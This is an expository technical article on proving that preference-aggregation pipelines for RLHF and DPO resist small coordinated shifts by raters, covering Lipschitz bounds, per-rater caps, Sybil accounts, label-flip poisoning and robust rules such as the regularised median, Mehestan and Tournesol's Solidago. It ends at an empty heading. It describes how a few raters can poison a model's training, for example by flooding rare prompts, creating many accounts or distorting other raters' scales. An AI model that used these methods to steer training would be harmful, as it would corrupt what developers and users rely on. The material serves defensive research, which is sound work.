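# Bounded-input bounded-output guarantees for preference aggregation pipelines

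## How human feedback becomes model behaviour

A preference aggregation pipeline turns many people's judgements of a language model's answers into a trained model. The standard training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and NVIDIA have all used on their chat models. A bounded-input bounded-output guarantee for such a pipeline would be a mathematical proof that a small change in the judgements can cause only a small change in the trained model. The term comes from control engineering.

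Raters, the people whose judgements are used in training, may be paid annotators or ordinary users. The most important change in their judgements is a coordinated shift, in which several raters move in the same direction. Sometimes this is poisoning, where a group agrees to mark answers dishonestly to change what the model learns. Often the shift is unplanned. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes habits that many raters share, such as favouring flattering or long answers, and warns that the finished model easily picks them up. A proof must show that the bound holds for any shift up to a given size, whatever the raters' motives.

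### One comparison, from rater to reward model

Suppose a user asks how to descale a kettle. The model produces two answers, A and B, and a rater reads both and picks A. This judgement is called a comparison. Some companies collect comparisons in a dedicated labelling tool, while others show two answers side by side inside the product, as ChatGPT has done. Anthropic's early raters marked their preference on an eight-point scale with no midpoint, but training used only which answer they preferred, not how strongly. Picking A means only that the rater preferred it to B, and both answers may be wrong.

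Companies buy much of this work from outside vendors. In Lambert's account, a smaller contract costs about half a million dollars and runs for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The early batches are of poor quality, so the buyer can expect to discard a larger share of them. Discarding data is a step of the pipeline, and if the rule for it depends on the judgements themselves, a proof has to cover that rule too.

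The surviving comparisons from all raters go into one dataset. The usual training formula averages over comparisons with no term for who made them, so someone who submits 500 has 500 times the weight of someone who submits one. On a rare prompt, a few people can supply most of the evidence.

Engineers then fit a reward model to the pool. This is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the score r(x, y) of answer y to prompt x. The link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, in which every answer has a hidden strength and the raters' choices are noisy evidence of it:

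P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and A has a 73% chance of winning. Fitting reverses this calculation. If 73 of 100 raters chose A, and nothing else in the data bears on the kettle, the best-fitting gap is ln(73/27), very nearly 1. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change any probability, because the probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores.

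In practice, comparisons on other prompts also affect the scores of answers about the kettle. Training adjusts the network to minimise the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over the whole pool of comparisons, and the same network scores the answers to every prompt. A comparison about kettles therefore also changes the scores of answers about coffee machines, and perhaps of answers with no visible connection to either. This is the main reason why counting votes prompt by prompt is not enough to determine how far a group of raters can shift the result.

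### From scores to a policy

The next step treats the language model as a policy, a probability distribution π(y|x) over answers y to each prompt x. Training starts from a reference model, π_ref, which is usually the model after it has learned the question-and-answer format from written examples. The policy generates answers to a set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT), the reward model scores each answer, and an optimiser shifts probability towards the answers with high scores.

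Without a brake this goes wrong, because the reward model only approximates what people want. Push hard enough and the policy drifts into text with high scores and little sense: repeated phrases, sudden switches of language, tidy mathematical steps that lead to absurd results. The usual brake, which Lambert finds in most implementations as of 2026, is a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the reference model. The quantity to maximise is then

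average of r(x, y) over answers drawn from π, minus β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), again over answers drawn from π. It is zero when the two distributions match and grows large when the policy assigns substantial probability to answers that the reference model would almost never give. A larger β penalises this divergence more heavily, which keeps the policy closer to the reference model it started from.

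This problem has an exact solution. Both terms are averages over answers drawn from π, so they combine into the average of r − β log(π/π_ref). Dividing by −β turns the task into minimising the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β, which is the same as the average of log[π / (π_ref · exp(r/β))]. The expression under π does not yet sum to 1 over all answers. Dividing it by its own sum, Z(x), makes it a proper distribution and leaves behind a term −log Z(x) that does not depend on π. What remains is a KL divergence between π and that distribution, and a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when its two arguments coincide. So the best policy is

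π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In words: take the reference model, multiply each answer's probability by the exponential of its score over β, and rescale.

Suppose A and B are the only possible answers about the kettle and the reference model gives each of them half the time. The policy's probability of A is then σ(gap/β), which is the Bradley-Terry formula with the gap divided by β. With a gap of 1 and β = 1, the model gives answer A 73% of the time, exactly as often as raters chose it. At β = 0.5 the model gives A 88% of the time, and at β = 0.1 it gives A 99.995% of the time, although raters still chose A only 73% of the time.

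Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible answer. Training instead estimates the objective from samples, takes many small steps and stops at some point. A bound on the formula therefore applies to an idealised pipeline, and extending it to a real one requires showing how close training came to the optimum.

### Pipelines without a separate reward model

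*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which inverts the solution above to express the reward in terms of the best policy. The reward equals β log(π/π_ref) plus β log Z(x), and the second term is the same for both answers to a prompt. That term therefore cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, leaving a loss that contains only the policy, the reference model and the comparisons, which engineers can minimise without reinforcement learning. A thumbs up or thumbs down needs different treatment because the user has judged one answer, not a pair. *KTO* (2024) presents a method for such labels, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. It raises the log-ratio log(π/π_ref) of answers marked good and lowers that of answers marked bad, both relative to a baseline that estimates the current KL divergence, with a separate weight for each kind of label. Such labels are cheaper and faster to collect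 than comparisons, so developers can gather more of them. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on KTO to train models that write code.

Dropping the separate reward model does not remove the problem because, as Lambert stresses, DPO still fits a reward implicitly through the policy's log-ratios. *KTO* gives a worst case in which the best DPO policy produces the minority's preferred answer more often than the majority's, although the implied reward ranks the two correctly. The closed form shows how this can happen. If the reference model produced B a thousand times as often as A, a reward gap of 1 in A's favour at β = 1 would multiply A's odds by only 2.7. Because DPO merges reward fitting and policy optimisation into one stage, a proof has to bound them together.

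### Deployment and the next round

Once the company releases the model, users give new feedback by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down or by choosing between two answers. Lambert also discusses using behaviour that isn't meant as a rating, such as asking for the answer again or closing the tab. Meta gathered preference data for Llama 2 in 14 stages and documented five rounds of RLHF. The leading models of 2026 go through many rounds.

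Comparisons are most useful when the answers in them come from a recent version of the same model, so companies collect new ones as training proceeds. A shift in one round therefore affects which answers raters see in the next. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes RLHF as a control loop in which the language model is the system, human feedback is the signal and reinforcement learning is the controller. This description is fair, but its parts must be quantified before it can be used to prove anything.

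### Stability, gain and the Lipschitz constant

Control theory, which goes back to the feedback amplifier that H. S. Black developed in 1927, treats a system as a box that takes in one signal and puts out another. The system is bounded-input bounded-output (BIBO) stable if every input that stays within some limit produces an output that stays within some limit. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, give the integrator as a counterexample. It adds up everything it receives, so a constant input of 1 makes its output grow without limit.

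The formal definition of bounded-input bounded-output (BIBO) stability is stricter than the name suggests. It requires a single constant C such that, for every input, the size of the output is at most C times the size of the input. The smallest such constant is the gain. KTH's *EL2620 Nonlinear Control* (2010), a set of lecture slides, defines the gain as the largest amplification from input to output and equates BIBO stability with a finite gain.

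Whether a system is stable can depend on how one measures the size of its inputs and outputs. Dahleh and colleagues describe a system that repeats its first input value forever. Its gain is at most 1 when size means peak value, but it is unstable when size means total energy, because a brief input can produce an endless output. Anyone who states a guarantee for a training pipeline must likewise choose how to measure the size of both the raters' feedback and the model's answers.

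In these definitions size means distance from zero, and that fits a training pipeline badly. Nobody cares how the model compares with one trained on no feedback. The interesting comparison is between two runs, one with the coordinated shift and one without it. The number for that purpose is the Lipschitz constant: a function f has Lipschitz constant L if

|f(u) − f(v)| ≤ L · |u − v| for every pair of inputs u and v

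For a pipeline, then, gain should mean the largest output change per unit of input change. A system that outputs 0 for any input below 1 and copies any other input has a gain of 1 when measured from zero, because its output never exceeds its input. Yet at the threshold, a tiny increase in input makes the output jump from 0 to 1. *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems* (Zames, 1966) treats boundedness and continuity separately, with parallel sets of theorems for each.

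Lipschitz constants are convenient because they multiply. If f has constant L and feeds into g, which has constant M, then

|g(f(u)) − g(f(v))| ≤ M · |f(u) − f(v)| ≤ M · L · |u − v|

In a toy pipeline, let u be the share of raters who choose answer A. A scoring stage converts u into a score gap of 4(u − 0.5), which multiplies any change in u by 4, so its gain is 4. A policy stage with β = 0.5 converts a score gap d into the probability σ(2d) of answer A. The maximum slope of this function is 0.5, at d = 0, so the gain of the whole pipeline is at most 4 × 0.5 = 2. If 5% of the raters change sides, the probability of answer A moves by at most 10 percentage points.

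In the toy example, starting from an even split, the switch raises the probability from 50% to 59.9%, nearly the full change the bound allows. When the share of raters goes from 90% to 95%, the probability rises only from 96.1% to 97.3%, so the bound still holds but is no longer informative. This looseness is familiar in control theory. For one feedback loop in the KTH slides, multiplying gains proves stability only at feedback strengths below 1/2, while an exact method proves it at every positive strength. Multiplying gains fails completely if any stage has no finite gain, because the product is then infinite and gives no bound, however small the other gains are.

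Requiring only bounded outputs, as the name BIBO suggests, would not exclude any pipeline, because the outputs are probabilities and always lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a model always gives answer A if most of 1,001 raters chose it, and always gives B otherwise. If 501 raters chose A and one of them switches to B, the probability of A drops from 1 to 0. The output stays bounded, but the vote share changed by only 1/1,001, so the gain is 1,001, and it grows with the number of raters.

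A useful guarantee therefore requires the output change to shrink to zero as the input change does. *Input–Output Stability* (Teel, Georgiou and colleagues, 2011) defines stability with an analogous condition, bounding the output by a function of the input's size that is continuous, never decreases and equals zero at zero. For differences between two training runs, a bound that is a straight line through zero gives the Lipschitz condition. A square-root bound would also qualify, but it is much weaker for small changes, since a 1% change among raters could still move the output by 10%.

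Input-to-state stability (ISS) is the corresponding guarantee for a pipeline that runs in repeated rounds. It ensures that the system's distance from its resting point shrinks to a level determined by the size of the disturbance. Differential privacy (DP) applies to training that deliberately includes randomness, and guarantees that changing one record alters the probability of any training outcome by at most a fixed factor.

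## Stating the guarantee: what counts as a small shift and a bounded change

A Lipschitz bound means nothing until someone fixes its measures of input and output change. Bailie, Gong and Meng (2025), in *Differential Privacy Meets Invariant Statistics*, make this point about differential privacy, most versions of which they can write as a Lipschitz condition:

D(P_x, P_x′) ≤ ε · d(x, x′)

Here x and x′ are two possible datasets and d is the distance between them. P_x is the probability distribution of outputs that x produces, D is a distance between such distributions, and ε is the bound. A value of ε can't be interpreted without knowing which d and D were used.

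They also list ways to make ε smaller without changing the system. A company can treat one message as the unit of change even when each user sends many, or it can look at fewer of the possible outputs. With a preference aggregation pipeline, a company could similarly state its bound per comparison when the threat comes from whole raters, and measure the output only on prompts where little changes.

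### Comparisons, raters and caps

In a dataset of 100,000 comparisons from 5,000 raters, 20 each, five raters who coordinate control 100 comparisons. That is 0.1% of the comparisons and 0.1% of the raters, so it hardly matters which we use to measure the shift. If the five submit 2,000 more comparisons each, they are still 0.1% of the raters, but they control 10,100 of 110,000 comparisons, about 9%. A proof that allows for changes to 1% of the data no longer covers them.

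A guarantee per comparison weakens quickly when it has to cover a whole rater. Suppose that changing one comparison alters the probability of any training outcome by a factor of at most 1.1. Changing all the comparisons from a rater who gave 20 could then alter it by a factor of up to 1.1^20, or about 6.7. For a rater who gave 2,020, the limit is a number with 84 digits, which is too large to be a useful bound. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines its guarantee per user. Two datasets count as neighbours if they differ only in one person's labels, however many labels that person gave.

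The proof therefore requires a cap on comparisons per rater. If nobody can contribute more than c comparisons, k raters control at most k·c, so with a cap of 20 the five raters again control at most 100. The company can discard the surplus or reduce the weight of each comparison so that every rater's total weight stays within the limit. Either way it loses information it has paid for, because an annotator who made 500 careful comparisons counts for no more than one who made 20.

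A cap on the total doesn't protect individual prompts. The five raters could place all 100 of their comparisons on ten rare prompts and supply nearly all the evidence there. Fractions are a poor measure for such prompts. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about systems where each voter scores only a few of very many items, since a manipulator can be the only voter on an item that no honest voter has scored. The paper instead proposes Lipschitz resilience, which requires that removing any one voter change each score by at most L. F voters can then move a score by at most F·L, whatever share of the votes they hold. Experiments on poisoned language models also suggest that counts matter more than fractions.

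### One person, many accounts

The proof is about people, but a company can only apply its cap to accounts. Creating fake identities to gain influence is called a Sybil attack. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) gives majority voting as the typical target, since an attacker can outnumber the honest voters. In the running example, five people with 100 accounts each could submit 10,000 comparisons, again 9% of the data, without exceeding the cap of 20 per account.

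There is a market in accounts for paid annotation work. Reporters for AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* posed as account holders and contacted people who buy, sell and rent accounts on Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI. One man, who said he managed a team of workers in Kenya, complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. Another claimed to get ten false accounts approved every day. These are the traders' own figures. The people involved wanted wages, and the investigation found no attempt to steer a model. It also found several family members working through one account. Outlier replied that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it promptly investigates suspicious accounts.

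*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) describes models deployed in Google's phone keyboard, with a privacy guarantee that applies to each device. The paper acknowledges that the guarantee is weaker for someone who takes part with several devices.

Total voting weight is a better input measure than the number of accounts if weight is hard to obtain. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) describes how Tournesol, a site where volunteers compare YouTube videos, assigns this weight. Users get full trust for an email address that is hard to get in bulk, such as a World Health Organization address, but not for a free Proton address. Users can also vouch for each other, but nobody's trust can exceed 1. With Tournesol's settings, one user's vouches can change the total trust in the system by at most four times the trust that user has received.

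Tournesol lets untrusted accounts vote, but the extra weight it gives them on any video adds up to at most 2 plus 10% of the trusted weight. If 50 fully trusted people have publicly rated a video, untrusted accounts get at most 7 units in total, whether there are ten of them or 10,000.

### Random errors and chosen ones

Two changes of the same size can have very different effects. Suppose each of 10,000 prompts has two answers, A and B, which are compared ten times, and A wins seven of the ten comparisons. If 100 of the 100,000 labels flip at random, the chance that even one prompt ends up with a majority for B is about 1 in 3,000, because at least three of that prompt's votes for A would have to flip. Someone who chooses which 100 labels to flip can reverse the majority on 33 prompts.

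Random errors mostly weaken the signal. If a quarter of the labels become coin tosses, a 73% majority shrinks to 67% and the fitted score gap falls from 1 to 0.72, but A stays ahead. Reward models trained on noisy labels also degrade gradually. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with 25% random labels scored 0.804 on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, close to its score without added noise. It scored 0.757 with 50% random labels and fell to about chance only at 100%. These results are not evidence of resistance to poisoning, because an attacker chooses which labels to flip.

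Honest mistakes often follow a pattern too. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models errors whose probability depends on the content and the pair of answers. If raters tend to mistake length for quality, their errors all favour the longer answer, and hiring more raters with the same habit won't average them out.

Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, define a worst-case adversary who inspects the whole dataset and then sets at most a fraction α of the labels to any value. They also distinguish between corruption before and after labels are randomized for privacy. Some privacy methods flip labels at random at a known rate and correct for this afterwards. Suppose each label flips with probability 1/4. If a share p of raters prefers A, the share recorded for A will be about q = 1/4 + p/2, so the correction is p = 2q − 1/2.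 An adversary who switches 1% of the labels from B to A before the random flips moves q by half a percentage point, which the correction doubles to one point. Switching 1% after the flips moves q by a full point, which the correction doubles to two. Zhou and colleagues find that corruption after the flips is also harder to withstand in both RLHF and DPO under linear models.

### Measuring the change in the model

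Scores are the easiest output to bound, because a reward model produces them directly. Only the gaps between scores affect the policy, and if each score moves by at most s, a gap can move by up to 2s.

The total variation distance between two policies on one prompt is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of answers. If the chance of answer A rises from 50% to 55% and the chance of answer B falls by the same amount, the distance is 0.05. A guarantee has to specify whether its bound holds on every prompt or only on average, because an attack that completely replaced the answers to one prompt in 10,000 would produce an average distance of only 0.0001.

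Even a bound that holds for every prompt can allow a large relative increase in rare harm. Suppose one model gives dangerous instructions in one answer per million and the shifted model does so in one per thousand. The total variation distance between them could be as low as 0.001, yet over ten million conversations the shifted model would give about 10,000 dangerous answers instead of 10. Bounding the ratio of the two probabilities, or the harmful probability itself, would address this.

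Theoretical work often uses average reward as the measure. Zhou and colleagues, for example, measure how much true reward the trained policy loses relative to a comparison policy. Average reward summarises overall quality, but a dangerous answer with a reward of −10 that appears once in a thousand conversations lowers it by only about 0.01. Two policies can also earn the same average reward with entirely different answers. Outside theory, nobody has the true reward function needed to calculate it.

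Some outputs are yes-or-no outcomes, such as which of two answers ranks higher, and a small shift can flip them. Suppose answer A scores 2.00 and answer B scores 1.99, and a shift lowers A by 0.01 and raises B by 0.01. If the reference model gives both answers equally often and β = 1, the policy's probability of A falls only from 50.25% to 49.75%. But the ranking flips, and a system that always returns the top-scoring answer switches from A to B. Such flips also happen on real leaderboards.

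A ranking has no finite Lipschitz constant, for the same reason that a majority vote has none. The guarantee can instead use the margin between scores. If no score moves by more than s, any two answers whose scores are more than 2s apart keep their order. With L = 0.01 and five coordinated raters, s is 0.05, so the guarantee covers only pairs whose scores differ by more than 0.1.

### The cost of stability

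A pipeline is easiest to prove stable when its output doesn't depend on the raters' comparisons. As Bailie and colleagues note, a mechanism with a constant output achieves ε = 0 under any version of differential privacy. A company could match that by discarding all the comparisons and releasing the reference model. They warn that the guarantee is empty if someone picks the constant after looking at the data, because the output then depends on the data. The same applies when a team picks β or the final version of the model after studying the comparisons. Unless the proof covers that choice, the stated gain is too low.

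Gain limits above zero also suppress raters' preferences. Suppose 20 raters all prefer A on a rare prompt, and L = 0.01. Assume that both answers start with equal scores and equal probability, and that no other data affects them. The raters can raise A's score and lower B's by at most 0.2 each, so at β = 1 the unanimous group gets A at most 60% of the time. The same limit protects against manipulation, since five manipulators on this prompt could get their answer at most 52.5% of the time.

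Allouah and colleagues find the same tension in their voting algorithm. The number of voters per item that suffices to recover a unanimous preference grows in proportion to 1/L. For four items with true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2, their formula gives about 1,280 voters per item at L = 0.1, and ten times as many at L = 0.01. Nobody knows whether every algorithm needs a number of voters that grows this way. For majorities, they conjecture that no Lipschitz-resilient method can always recover a preference shared by most of the sufficiently active voters.

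The mathematics also doesn't distinguish a sincere minority from manipulators. Suppose 50 of the 5,000 raters use wheelchairs and mark down travel advice that involves stairs. Fifty people paid to damage a travel company's reputation could submit the same labels. The pipeline receives only the labels, not the motives behind them, so any bound on how much the paid raters can change the model applies equally to the wheelchair users.

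The case for limits depends on how much damage a few people can do without them. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that a single strategic rater can make one existing method's policy almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. In their example, the rater gains much more influence over the policy by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody, including the rater, cares about.

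They also prove that if a method is strategyproof, meaning no rater can gain by misreporting, it can end up with only 1/k of the best achievable average welfare, where k is the number of raters. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, under which a strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. This trade-off is different from the one between stability and responsiveness. A rule that follows one fixed rater is strategyproof, but its gain with respect to that rater is as large as it can be, so proving that a method is strategyproof doesn't show that each rater's influence is small.

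The choice of L is partly political. A small L makes sense where a few people could do serious harm and the default behaviour is acceptable, but it makes less sense where the default serves some group poorly, since that group's feedback may be the only way to correct it. A company can give such a group more weight, but it should then prove its bound with those weights included.

### A template for the claim

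Privacy researchers have dealt with incomplete claims for longer. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) recommends that anyone reporting a guarantee state whom users must trust, which uses of the data it covers, the unit of protection and the definition of neighbouring datasets. That definition matters because replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) treats a guarantee for replacement as about twice as strong as one for addition or removal with the same ε.

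*Mayfly* (2024), which describes a system for collecting statistics from phones, specifies each item on the checklist: a trusted provider, devices that opted in, addition or removal of one device, and ε = 2 per week. The time period is easy to overlook, but over a year the simplest bound for a device that takes part every week is ε = 104, which is vacuous. A pipeline with many training rounds likewise needs a bound that covers all of them.

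*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) comes closest to a complete claim for preference training. For any set of at most K flipped comparisons, it bounds how far a defended DPO run can end up from ordinary DPO on clean data, both in parameters and in the KL divergence between the two policies. The bound assumes a log-linear policy, in which a weighted sum of fixed features determines each answer's probability, and training that stays within a bounded region. It includes the error that the defence itself introduces even without an attack.

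K counts comparisons, so with a cap of 20 comparisons per account and one account per person, K = 100 covers five raters. But the claim covers only flipped labels, so it would not apply to the five raters who added 2,000 comparisons each.

A well-formed claim about a pipeline could follow this pattern:

> If at most *k* people, with at most *c* comparisons each, make *these kinds of change*, knowing *this much* about the data, then *these steps* of the pipeline produce a model whose *output measure* differs from that of *this baseline* by at most *this bound*, on *every prompt or on average*, over *this many rounds*, provided *these assumptions* hold.

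For the running example, with a bound chosen only for illustration, it would read:

> If at most five people, with at most 20 comparisons each, change any of their labels after seeing the whole dataset, then one round of reward fitting and policy training produces a model within total variation distance 0.02 of the model trained on the original labels, on every prompt. This holds if each person has one account and training reaches the optimum.

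## Combining raters so that none can move a score far

The first stage to bound is the rule that combines many raters' scores for one answer into a single score. Suppose for now that each rater has given a number to every answer they judged; fitting such numbers from comparisons adds further error. Allouah and colleagues call a rule Lipschitz resilient if deleting one rater can move any score by at most L. This limit must hold for every possible set of votes, including one where a rater gives a score of one billion to an answer that nobody else has scored. Adding noise proportional to L to a resilient rule's scores also makes them differentially private.

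Changing a vote is equivalent to deleting it and adding another, so it can move a score by up to 2L. At L = 0.01, five raters who change their votes can therefore move a score by up to 0.1, rather than 0.05, from its value under their honest votes. A claim that compares the trained model with one trained on the original labels has to use the larger figure.

### Why the mean and the median fail

If four raters score an answer 0, a fifth can raise its mean score to 10 by submitting 50. Restricting votes to between −1 and 1 prevents this, and each rater then has very little influence on the mean of an answer with 1,000 votes. But if an answer has no other votes, a single vote of 1 still sets its mean to 1.

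The median, which statisticians recommend for data with outliers, ignores the vote of 50 and stays at 0. But if an answer has no other votes, a single rater's vote becomes the median, however large it is. One vote can also move the median far when there are many voters. If 500 raters vote 0 and 500 vote 1, every number from 0 to 1 splits them evenly, and Allouah and colleagues take the one closest to 0. One more vote for 1 then moves the median from 0 to 1. If the second group had voted 100 instead, one more vote for 100 would have moved the median by 100, so no fixed L limits how far one vote can move it.

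### The regularised median

The median is the number z with the smallest total distance to the votes. Allouah and colleagues add a penalty for moving away from zero, and call the result the quadratically regularised median. It is the z that minimises

z²/(2L) + Σ |z − θₙ|

where θₙ is the vote of rater n. The slope of this function is easy to work out. Each vote above z contributes −1, each vote below z contributes +1, and the penalty contributes z/L. At the minimum these cancel, so

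z = L × (number of votes above z − number of votes below z)

unless z comes to rest exactly on a vote. Every rater pulls with one unit of force, so a vote of one billion pulls no harder than a vote of 1.

The proof of resilience uses strong convexity, which means that the slope rises by at least a fixed amount for each unit of z. Here that amount is 1/L, because the penalty's slope rises by 1/L per unit and the slope of the distance terms never falls as z increases. Deleting one rater changes the slope by at most 1 at every z, so the slope at the old minimum, which was 0, is now between −1 and 1. Since the slope rises by at least 1/L per unit, the new minimum is within L of the old one. Deleting F raters changes the slope by at most F, so the score moves by at most F·L.

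With L = 0.1, one attacker rating an unscored answer can move its score to 0.1 at most. The same limit applies to honest raters. If three of them all say 1, the score is only 0.3, and it takes ten to reach 1. After that, the score stays at 1 however many more agree.

The penalty removes the jump in close votes. If 50 raters vote 1 and 50 vote 0, the score is 0. At 51 to 49 it is 0.2, and at 55 to 45 it reaches 1. Each rater who changes sides moves it by 0.2, which is 2L.

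The penalty also keeps the score of an answer with few votes close to zero. Someone has to decide what a score of zero means, and for such answers that decision can matter more than the votes.

### A mean that resists a few raters

Medians discard information about how many people disagree. With 60 votes for 1 and 40 for 0, the regularised median at L = 0.1 is 1, as if everyone agreed. Allouah and colleagues also need a rule that returns the ordinary mean once enough people have voted. Their Lipschitz-robustified mean works as follows:

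1. Compute the regularised median with L/4 in place of L.
2. Take an interval around it that extends L·n/4 in each direction, where n is the number of votes.
3. Move every vote outside the interval to its nearest end, then average all the votes.

Deleting a rater can shift the centre of the interval by L/4 and shrink its half-width by L/4. It also removes one of the n votes from the average. Those votes all lie in an interval of width L·n/2, so removing one moves the average by at most L/2. The three effects add up to at most L.

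The interval widens as more people vote, and eventually it contains every honest vote. If all votes lie between −Δ and Δ, the rule returns their exact mean once there are at least 8Δ/L voters. For votes between −1 and 1 and L = 0.1, that is 80 voters.

| Votes on one answer (L = 0.1) | Mean | Median | Regularised median | Robustified mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote of 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
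| Three votes of 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Ten votes of 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 51 votes of 1, 49 of 0 | 0.51 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.51 |
| 60 votes of 1, 40 of 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |

### Raters who use different scales

Some raters score everything between 4 and 6, while others use the whole range from 1 to 10. The usual remedy is to stretch each rater's scores so that their lowest becomes 0 and their highest becomes 1. This fails when people score different items. Suppose item 1 has a true quality of 1, item 2 a quality of 2, and so on up to item 300. One rater scores items 1, 2 and 10, and another scores items 1, 2 and 300. After stretching, items 10 and 300 both get a 1.

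Allouah and colleagues prove that this problem affects a broad class of rules that normalise each rater's scores separately and then combine them item by item. Even if all raters are honest and agree completely, the correlation between the result and the truth can fall towards zero as the number of items grows.

Mehestan uses the items that raters have in common to put their scores on the same scale. After stretching, the gap between items 1 and 2 is 1/9 for the first rater and 1/299 for the second. They were judging the same gap, so the second rater's scores should be multiplied by about 33. Each rater in effect proposes a scaling factor for every other rater who scored at least two of the same items, provided neither rater gave those items equal scores. Mehestan combines the proposals with the robustified mean, finds a shift for each rater in the same way, and takes the regularised median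 of the adjusted scores for each item.

This creates a new way to attack. A malicious rater can propose a tiny factor for opponents, so that their preferences almost vanish from items the attacker never scored. Mehestan therefore runs every step at L/7, and the proof adds up what one rater can do:

- Through the scaling factors, the rater moves anyone's scaled scores by at most L/7.
- Each proposed shift compares two raters' scaled scores, so it moves by up to 2L/7. The robustified mean can double a change in its inputs, which makes 4L/7, and the rater's own proposals add L/7. Shifts therefore move by at most 5L/7.
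- Adjusted scores move by at most L/7 + 5L/7 = 6L/7. The final median passes this on without amplifying it, and the rater's own vote adds the last L/7.

Most of the allowance goes on indirect effects, and only a seventh of it on the rater's own vote for the item.

The method needs many voters per item. The published formula gives 1,280 for the earlier four-item example, but that looks too low, because the proof applies the robustified mean's threshold at the full L, while the algorithm runs it at L/7. The same argument with L/7 gives seven times as many voters, or about 8,960. Computing time is another obstacle, since in the worst case it grows with the square of the number of raters times the square of the number of items. For 5,000 raters and 10,000 items, that product is 2.5 million billion.

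Allouah and colleagues tested Mehestan on simulated votes from 150 raters on 300 items. Each honest rater's scores were a stretched and shifted copy of the same true scores. Taking the median for each item didn't recover the true scores, even after stretching each rater's scores first. Mehestan did recover them once raters scored enough items. When votes were very sparse, it did worse than stretching plus the median, because too few raters had scored the same items.

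In the attack experiments, honest raters scored about 8% of the items, while the malicious ones scored everything and all submitted the same random numbers. Mehestan did badly with no limit on L, because the attackers could distort everyone else's scale. It did better at L = 0.1, and without attackers that limit reduced accuracy only slightly. Random numbers are a mild attack. Someone who chose votes to damage particular items could do more harm, and only the theorem covers that case.

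The accuracy guarantee applies only when all raters agree. Allouah and colleagues conjecture that resilience rules out a similar guarantee for majorities. When one rater can flip the majority, a rule that follows the majority must change which answer it favours when that rater switches. It can do this without a jump only if it scores the two answers almost equally near a tie, as the regularised median does at 51 to 49. They don't prove that a majority guarantee is impossible in general when votes are sparse, but if they are right, a company can't promise both that small groups have little influence and that the majority always gets its way.

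### Solidago, a working example

Tournesol, a site where volunteers compare YouTube videos, has used an adapted version of these rules since September 2023. Hoang and colleagues reported in 2024 that Tournesol's pipeline, Solidago, had used more than 190,000 comparisons by over 10,000 active users to score over 35,000 videos.

Solidago first assigns trust and voting rights. It then fits a separate set of scores to each user's comparisons, puts these scores on a common scale, combines them across users and displays the result between −100 and 100. To save computing time, at most 100 of the most active users determine the common scale. Because people mostly compare videos they like, Solidago shifts the scores so that only about 15% of them fall below zero. A score of zero then represents a random YouTube video. Solidago combines users' scores with a variant of the regularised median that targets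 the 20th percentile, so a video that divides opinion ranks below one that nearly everyone finds good.

Solidago's bound counts voting rights where Mehestan's counted people. If w and w′ are two lists of voting rights, then

|score(w) − score(w′)| ≤ L × Σ |wᵤ − w′ᵤ|

where the sum runs over users u. Tournesol uses L = 0.1, so removing a user with a voting right of 0.3 changes a video's score by at most 0.03. Spreading the same total right over 1,000 accounts gains nothing.

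Tournesol recommends only videos with a displayed score of at least 20. The displayed score is 100x/√(1 + x²), where x is the combined score. Two users with full voting rights can raise x to 0.2, which displays as 19.6. Hoang and colleagues conclude that a recommendation requires at least three contributors.

One person may still control three contributing accounts. On a video that no trusted user has rated, Tournesol gives untrusted accounts at most two units of voting right in total, which leaves them just short of the threshold. If one trusted user and two free untrusted accounts rate the video, all three get full voting rights, and the bound then allows a displayed score of up to 28.7.

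The bound also covers only the combining step, with everyone's scaled scores held fixed. In the full pipeline, removing one user can change other users' trust, the common scale, and the estimate of spread by which Solidago divides every score. Hoang and colleagues say they have no end-to-end guarantee and list one as future work.

A bigger obstacle to applying Tournesol's method to language models is that, for security, it lets users directly influence only the videos they have compared. A reward model has to score answers that nobody has rated, so a judgement about one answer must affect others. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) gives a resilience bound for a scoring method that uses features of the items and learns from both ratings and comparisons. Adding, removing or changing one judgement moves the learned scores by at most a fixed amount, so limiting each rater's influence also requires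 a cap on the number of judgements per rater. That bound depends on how widely the method expects scores to vary before it sees any data. Halving the expected spread cuts the bound to a quarter, but the scores then fit the data less well.

### Removing the incentive to lie

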